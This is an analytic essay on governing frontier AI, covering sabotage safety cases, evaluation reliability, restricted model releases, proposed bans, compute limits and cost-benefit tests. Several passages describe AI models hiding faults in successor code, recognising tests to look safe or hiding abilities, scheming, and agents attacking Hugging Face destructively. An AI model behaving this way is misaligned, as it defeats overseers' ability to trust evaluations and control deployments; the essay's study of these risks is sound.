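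Take a model that is able to sabotage AI research, for instance by hiding faults in the code of its successor. The main claim might be that using it inside the company for the next three months adds no more than an agreed amount to the risk of catastrophe. A simplified argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The company has found the main ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe | Expert analysis and past incidents | Nobody has missed an important one |
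| The model probably has no aim to sabotage the work | Behavioural tests, training records, study of its internal workings | Such an aim would show up in these |
| The model could rarely cause serious damage if it tried | Tests of relevant abilities | The model did its best in the tests |
| Staff would usually stop an attempt in time | Trials with simulated sabotage | Real attempts would be no harder to catch |
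| The company will withdraw the model if these conditions change | Written triggers and a named person in charge | That person will act under pressure |

A catastrophe requires the model to have a harmful aim, be able to act on it, and get past the safeguards. Suppose a company puts these chances at 5%, 20% and 10%, with each of the last two conditional on the steps before it. The combined risk is then 5% × 20% × 10%, or 0.1%. Nobody can measure such chances precisely for AI, but writing them down shows which estimate the argument depends on most.

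### From sketches to published cases

In late 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical ASL-4 model able to sabotage research. One relied on studying the model's internal workings, another on safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to cause harm, and the third on the argument that training had given the model no incentive for sabotage. He acknowledged that none fully dealt with the risk.

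Anthropic then tried the method on real models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models from summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR reviewed the report. Google DeepMind has made a safety case that a model can't scheme, or secretly pursue goals of its own. Outside reviewers examined that case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

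Anthropic's misalignment safety case took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). The 60-page analysis examined nine representative routes to catastrophe. Bowman found that the usual approach, which divides the argument into a model's abilities, its aims and outside control, did not suit current models well. Working on real products also revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

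Anthropic published the pilot in October 2025, when people were already using the models it assessed. That is acceptable for a practice run, but a developer can't base a release decision on a safety case that comes after the release. Anthropic now aims to publish a risk report every three to six months. Developers can reuse much of an old argument, but new model abilities may undermine its assumptions.

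Outside review helps if the reviewers see the evidence. When Anthropic's policy requires such a review, the company promises reviewers an unredacted or lightly redacted report and lets them criticise its reasoning in public. It has also promised to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies.

### Evidence that the model can influence

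An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, or it may hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI's results for Astra made both possibilities harder to dismiss. Developers also use models to write tests, grade answers and summarise results, so a model may help produce the evidence about itself or its successor.

Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim. A safe model always passes their tests, and the tests catch 90% of harmful ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 0.5%:

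(5% × 10%) / (5% × 10% + 95%) ≈ 0.5%

If harmful models usually recognise the tests, so that the tests catch only 10% of them, the chance that a model is harmful after it passes is about 4.5%. The experts have then learned almost nothing from the pass. They can't easily tell this case from the other, because the model passed in both.

The same ability can undermine several claims at once, so a case that seems to have three separate kinds of evidence may have only one. In the earlier example, a model with a harmful aim might have hidden its skills, so that the real chance that it could cause serious damage was 80% instead of 20%. If it also got past the safeguards half the time, the risk would be 5% × 80% × 50%, or 2%, which is twenty times the first estimate.

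Researchers can reduce this problem by training a model to have a hidden fault and checking whether their tests detect it. Anthropic has tested its own arguments this way, though less extensively than it had intended. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Anthropic also reviewed a sample of its training data and found nothing that its existing checks had missed. This is mildly reassuring, but data that looks harmless can still produce unexpected behaviour.

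Evidence is more useful when it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, an outside team can check what the model has access to, or reproduce a result with tools the model did not write. Such evidence supports claims about safeguards better than claims about the model's goals, so a convincing safety case for a very capable model will probably have to rely on the safeguards.

A safety case can therefore justify a particular use of a model above the defined levels, but only where there is good evidence that the use is safe. If the model can manipulate its tests, the developer may have to conclude that nobody can show it is safe, and will still need a rule about what to do in that case.

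### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

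Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar one. Anthropic started with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected the model's abilities to spread soon, and said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

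Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had used the model since its release despite the restriction. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location using information from an earlier leak at another company. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic was investigating. There was no report that anyone had copied the weights, and SL5 security for the weights would have done little to stop a contractor from misusing working access to the model.

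Anthropic soon invited about 150 more organisations to the preview, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In June it introduced a successor, Mythos 5, and a counterpart for the general public, Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access on national security grounds. Two weeks later the government let over 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, as The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restrictions as export controls.

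By October, qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Generally available models, including Fable 5.1, blocked most cybersecurity work. In six months, Anthropic had moved from a list of about 50 chosen organisations to an application process.

Glasswing was a reasonable use of a limited release. The OpenBSD flaw and others are now fixed, and the fixes will remain useful after attackers get equally good tools. But Glasswing depended on people being able to use the extra time to fix flaws, so a few months' delay would help much less against a danger that nobody knows how to fix.

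### A single project for the most advanced AI

Some proposals would limit who may build the most advanced models as well as who may use them. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broadly human-level abilities). Member states would run one secure institution and prohibit everyone else from developing advanced AI. Like a designated repository, the institution would hold the hazard, but it would also create it.

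National versions have different aims. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project so that the United States would develop AGI first. Such a project could have government guards and security-cleared staff, but it would leave other countries free to build their own AGI and might encourage them to hurry.

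Supporters of a single international project expect two main benefits: attackers would have fewer targets, and the project could stop for safety reasons without losing to a competitor. Anthropic's weakened commitments show how much the second benefit could matter.

The main objection to a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controlled it could gain an enormous economic and military advantage, and nobody else would have a comparable model for checking the project's claims. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against merging the leading Western projects largely for this reason. A single site would also be a more valuable target for spies, so it would need better security than any one company has now. Shared international control could reduce the concentration of power, but it would give staff from rival states access to the same secrets.

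### How far the smallpox comparison carries

Such a project lacks most of the features that made confinement workable at the two smallpox repositories, which are its obvious model.

| | Smallpox virus | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the site guards | Samples in freezers | Files that anyone with access can copy |
| How others could make it | Rebuild the virus from DNA, which takes unusual skill | Train a similar model with enough chips, data and know-how |
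| Inspection | WHO visits, normally every two years | No international inspectorate |
| Number of capable actors | Two declared holders, plus laboratories skilled enough to attempt synthesis | Several American and Chinese developers |
| Commercial value | Very little | Large and growing |

An inventory can show that a vial of virus is missing, but even a perfect inventory may not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Someone could also grow more virus from a tiny sample, but would need a laboratory and would risk infection. Once someone posts a model's weights online, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

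One advantage of AI is that people can use a model from anywhere without holding its weights, whereas a scientist who needs live smallpox virus has to go to a laboratory that holds it. An AI repository could therefore serve many users, as Glasswing did. But Anthropic also offered Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which probably put copies of the weights in other companies' data centres.

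Independent training is a more serious problem than theft. Few people have a reason to rebuild smallpox virus, but several companies are training models like Mythos. Four months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI warned that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and there was no sign that OpenAI had taken anything from Mythos. Protecting Anthropic's weights perfectly would not have prevented this. To prevent it, a single project would have to control the chips and data centres that others could use to train a rival model.

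Major data centres are large, expensive and countable, so inspectors could probably find one more easily than a forgotten vial of a pathogen. Working out what its chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve an ordinary one. Inspectors might need access to software and records that companies treat as trade secrets and governments regard as strategic. Anthropic's method for tying answers to a particular set of weights might help inspectors check which model a site was running, but not whether another site had trained a different one.

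Commercial value makes restrictions hard to maintain. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview after the free period at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and many of its customers had good reasons to want it. In this respect, advanced AI is closer to poliovirus than to smallpox virus. Governments that restricted it would face constant requests for exceptions, some for medicine or defence.

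Confining AI to fewer holders mostly postpones the ceiling problem. The delay can be very valuable if people use it to repair software, build SL5 facilities or gather better evidence about a model. A single project could delay the problem longer than one company's restricted release, but only if its members could enforce a ban on training comparable models elsewhere.

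## Whether some AI development should be prohibited

Confining advanced AI to a few holders works only if somebody can stop everyone else from building it. Several groups have therefore proposed prohibiting some AI development, much as scientists have proposed for mirror life. Whether a ban would reduce harm depends largely on how much of the forbidden work would continue anyway and how dangerous that work would be.

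### Proposals for a ban

The broadest proposal, a one-sentence statement published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The ban would last until there is strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably. Over 50,000 people had signed the statement by November, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

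The institute's 2023 open letter asked only for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. A signatory of the newer statement stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but doesn't name anyone to judge whether they have been met. The World Health Assembly also made the destruction of smallpox virus depend on a consensus, and a few countries have prevented one ever since.

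The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has written a much more detailed proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that only a worldwide halt is an adequate response. Their draft treaty would ban countries from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to, "by any means". Nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, so the treaty would also ban work that brings it materially closer.

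The treaty's main limits use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, countries would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely.

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model like DeepSeek-R1 from scratch. That Chinese model, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, and nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

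A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored AI project. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

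Some campaigners have focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (18 November 2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing this and press for a law requiring its competitors to stop too. He gave no end date or condition for resuming.

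The institute was promoting a coalition letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart. The letter accuses Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about but doesn't ask for a ban. In September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) had urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, though a limit could be much weaker than a ban.

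### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the American non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI asked a California court to impose a ban. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants.

California nonprofits are asking a court for two prohibitions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Each defendant would be barred from developing or deploying a system more capable than its own best system on the day of filing, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Reports of the request include no end date, but a California court can modify or lift such an order if the facts or the law change materially.

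The plaintiffs rely on a state law against unlawful and unfair business practices. Much of their evidence is the companies' own warnings, such as a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". They also cite incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, found the evidence of safety problems substantial but thought the nonprofits would struggle to justify the court order they want. He objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Society allows aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly, because people can still test and monitor them. This is a fair criticism of the general argument, but the Hugging Face attack is direct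 evidence that control has failed at least once.

The court had not ruled by the day after the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Florida has asked another judge for a narrower order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

### Slowing down under conditions

Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind that September: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal destructively. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

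He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models are far more informative, so he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

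On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay with proposals for American law. It describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because everyone would lose its benefits. Amodei also believes developers can build powerful AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

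Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary on the essay, describes what the law would contain. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training and releases. Developers would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and could not train or deploy a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

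Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could end them.

In response to the first essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had argued that AI companies should not regulate themselves, especially a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The second essay partly answers this objection by asking for outside testers with legal power over Anthropic too. But a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker. According to *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a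 foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

### The case for building quickly

President Donald Trump favours rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of China, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). He has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

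His administration has acted mainly through voluntary agreements. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training and use. The accord has no mandatory timeline and no penalties, according to EconoTimes.

Supporters of rapid development can make a reasonable case without denying the dangers. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones might take the lead, leaving the United States with less influence over how people build and use AI. Everyone would also wait longer for new medicines and economic growth. Some supporters have a financial interest in speed. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's September plan, while the heads of several AI companies quickly endorsed it.

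| Position | What it would forbid | For how long | Who would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, some AI research, and large unmonitored groups of chips | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | A council that begins with the United States and China |
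| Future of Life Institute, November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, first at Anthropic and then by law elsewhere | No term given | Nobody named |
| Lawsuit by four non-profits | Systems better than each defendant's best on 12 November 2026, and autonomous AI research into them | No end date reported | The court |
| Amodei's proposed law | Early use of a much better model to improve the next, and models that outgrow their safeguards | 60 to 90 days for the first; until safeguards catch up for the second | The wait ends by itself; government or licensed testers could still block a model |
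| Trump administration | Nothing in advance | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### What the law already does

The European Union's AI Act has a prohibition at the top of a graded scheme. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires safeguards for high-risk ones, such as software that selects job applicants. For the category above that, "unacceptable risk", it bans a list of practices. The Act as adopted in 2024 listed eight:

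- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in a way that causes significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of the score
- predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
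- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time for policing, with exceptions such as searches for kidnap victims

The EU AI Act's eight bans took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They cover selling or using AI for particular purposes, so a company could train the most powerful model in the world without breaking any of them. The Act has separate duties for such models, and the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the market. "Unacceptable risk", the Act's category for the banned uses, is therefore a legal restriction, like Class 5 in the old American list of pathogens,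 and not a level for the most capable models.

The US Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them yet law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the government could go:

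- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

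Schiff's bill would make the largest change to what happens when the evidence is unclear, because a company would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Without that requirement, the company can release the model unless officials act in time. OpenAI's stop rule had a similar purpose, but OpenAI itself judged when it applied.

### A test for a ban that only some obey

Some people will break almost any ban, or work where it doesn't apply. Let *L* be the expected harm from the work if it stays legal, and *B* the benefit that a ban would sacrifice. Suppose a share *s* of the work continues anyway, and each unit of it does *k* times as much harm as before, because the people who continue are more careless or more secretive. The remaining harm is *skL*, so the ban prevents *L* − *skL*. It is worth having when:

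*L*(1 − *sk*) > *B*

The table shows the results if the remaining work is five times as harmful (*k* = 5).

| Share that continues (*s*) | Change in total harm | When the ban pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls by 100% | If *L* is greater than *B* |
| 0.1 | Falls by 50% | If *L* is more than twice *B* |
| 0.2 | No change | Never, if the ban has any cost |
| 0.3 | Rises by 50% | Never, if the ban has any cost |

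With *s* at 0.1, a ban can be worthwhile if the danger is large enough. With *s* at 0.3, a ban increases the harm, and the increase grows with *L*. The threshold is *s* = 1/*k*, which is one fifth here. If the people who continue are no more dangerous than those who stop (*k* = 1), a ban still prevents 70% of the harm when 30% of the work continues.

Much of the argument about AI is really about these four quantities:

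- *L*, the danger: Scher and colleagues reason from a 10% chance of extinction, while Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small.
- *B*, the benefit: Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Supporters of a ban argue that people can keep most of what current AI offers.
- *s*, the share that continues: MIRI's researchers believe the United States and China could together bring in or hold back nearly everyone else. Amodei doubts that a halt is feasible.
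- *k*, the relative harm: those who fear a Chinese lead assume that the developers who carry on will be more dangerous. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* write that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", which suggests a *k* nearer to 1.

More evidence that AI is dangerous therefore won't persuade someone who opposes a ban because of *s* or *k*. The California lawsuit has this weakness. It documents the danger at length, but an order would bind only five groups of companies and leave every Chinese developer free to continue.

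The test also treats harm as growing with the amount of work. Superintelligence may be different, because a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. If one remaining project eventually became as dangerous as all of today's projects combined, *sk* would equal 1 and the ban would only delay the harm. That is why MIRI's treaty has to cover the whole world. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with 191 parties, has probably limited the number of nuclear powers, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. A superintelligence treaty with four such failures might have achieved only delay.

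### Defining the forbidden work

Opponents of a ban point out that nobody can say exactly when a system becomes superintelligent. A test might be possible only after someone has built such a system, which would be too late to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for prohibiting a technology in advance. But that ban covers lasers specifically designed to blind people, while developers train general AI models for thousands of purposes, most of them harmless.

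The best reply is to forbid something that people can measure before the work starts. A limit on training FLOP does this, much as the 10-litre limit on cultures did in the 1976 rules for genetic engineering. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they set their limit low because setting it too high could do enormous harm.

The two orders sought in California are harder to apply. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at following instructions, so the court would have to choose which tests to use to judge whether it is "more capable". Each company's limit would be its own best model, which would also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead on 12 November.

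Autonomous AI research is no easier to define. The Future of Life Institute notes Anthropic's disclosure that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, but people still choose many of the goals and review the results. A court would have to decide how much human direction would keep research from counting as autonomous. Amodei's waiting period avoids part of this problem by restricting any use of the new model to improve future models' abilities, however closely people supervise it, though it still requires a definition of "significantly more capable".

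### Checking limits on computing power

A FLOP limit is useful only if rivals can check that others are obeying it. Scher and colleagues propose that governments first locate the world's existing AI chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections. Governments would then track new chips from the few companies able to make them and place those chips in monitored data centres.

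Inspectors at those centres would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might do some of this checking, which would reduce visits and the risk of exposing secrets. These features are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chip's software.

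This plan works best against very large projects. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a fast format used for training, and an efficient developer might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to pass 10²² FLOP. A small hidden group of chips could therefore easily carry out training that was supposed to need approval, and several groups linked over the internet could go further.

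Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, which makes much of the computation look the same as serving customers. Inspectors would probably need to see which programs were running and whether the model's weights were changing.

Better methods would gradually undermine any fixed compute limit. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. A training run of 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, could then produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now.

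MIRI's treaty restricts research for this reason, although research is much harder to inspect than data centres. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training used only permitted methods. MIRI acknowledges that this surveillance could help an authoritarian government, but thinks the race to superintelligence threatens to concentrate power even more.

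AI systems now do more AI research, which has already weakened this part of the plan. In late 2025, MIRI's researchers thought their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI development, countries would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026, and METR's estimate that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, suggest that models are at or near this point. A treaty written now would need to restrict how developers use their existing models, which would be more intrusive and harder to check.

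Evaluators inside companies could do some of that checking. Amodei proposes giving them access similar to an employee's, much like the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could confirm that a company was respecting a waiting period or a limit on AI research, but they could do nothing about a secret project elsewhere, so the search for chips would still be needed.

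### If careful developers stop and others continue

Supporters and opponents of a ban largely agree that one country should not expect to gain much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. According to Parekh, Amodei likewise says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

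A short delay can still be worthwhile if people have a specific use for it. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, is meant to give it time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. A company that waits six months without using the time loses its lead and does not reduce the danger. For the same reason, a pause is more valuable when researchers have models they can learn from, which is Amodei's main reason for supporting a slowdown now.

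Supporters of a treaty reply that the failure of a unilateral pause is a reason to stop together. Most of the leading developers are already in the United States and China, and a system that nobody could control would endanger both countries. The two could offer other countries security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, restrict chip exports to those that refused, and impose sanctions if necessary.

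That reply works only if both governments become far more worried than they are. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Enforcement could also be dangerous. Their proposed treaty would let countries go beyond sanctions to disrupt a forbidden project, and an attack on another state's data centre could start a war. During a long ban, leaders might come to fear a rival's secret project more than the technology itself, and decide to build the technology first.

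Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle at home. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", which the users say illegally restrains competition. All four companies are also defendants in the suit that seeks to make them stop. A law that set the pace for everyone would remove much of this difficulty, because the companies would no longer need to agree among themselves.

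### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI would also delay treatments, and some patients would die waiting for them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a ban reply that it would only delay most of AI's benefits. MIRI's treaty would allow people to use current models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But if the most valuable discoveries require more capable general models, a delay of decades would lead to many deaths.

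About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that during a ten-year delay 300 million people would die whom AI would have saved. Suppose also that continuing without a ban has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 800 million lives. Under the earlier test, with *k* = 5 and *s* = 0.1, a ban would prevent half of that expected loss, or 400 million deaths, which outweighs the 300 million from the delay.

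The result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. The ban passes the test only if the chance of extinction is above 7.5%, so it would fail at 5%. A 20-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths and fail even at 10%. If AI would instead prevent one million deaths a year, a ten-year ban would be worthwhile at any chance of extinction above 0.25%.

These calculations assume that researchers use the delay to remove the danger. If the same risk returned when the ban ended, the ban would have saved far fewer lives. The calculations also count only people alive today. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will consider extinction much worse than the loss of 8 billion lives, and will accept a long delay to avoid even a small chance of it.
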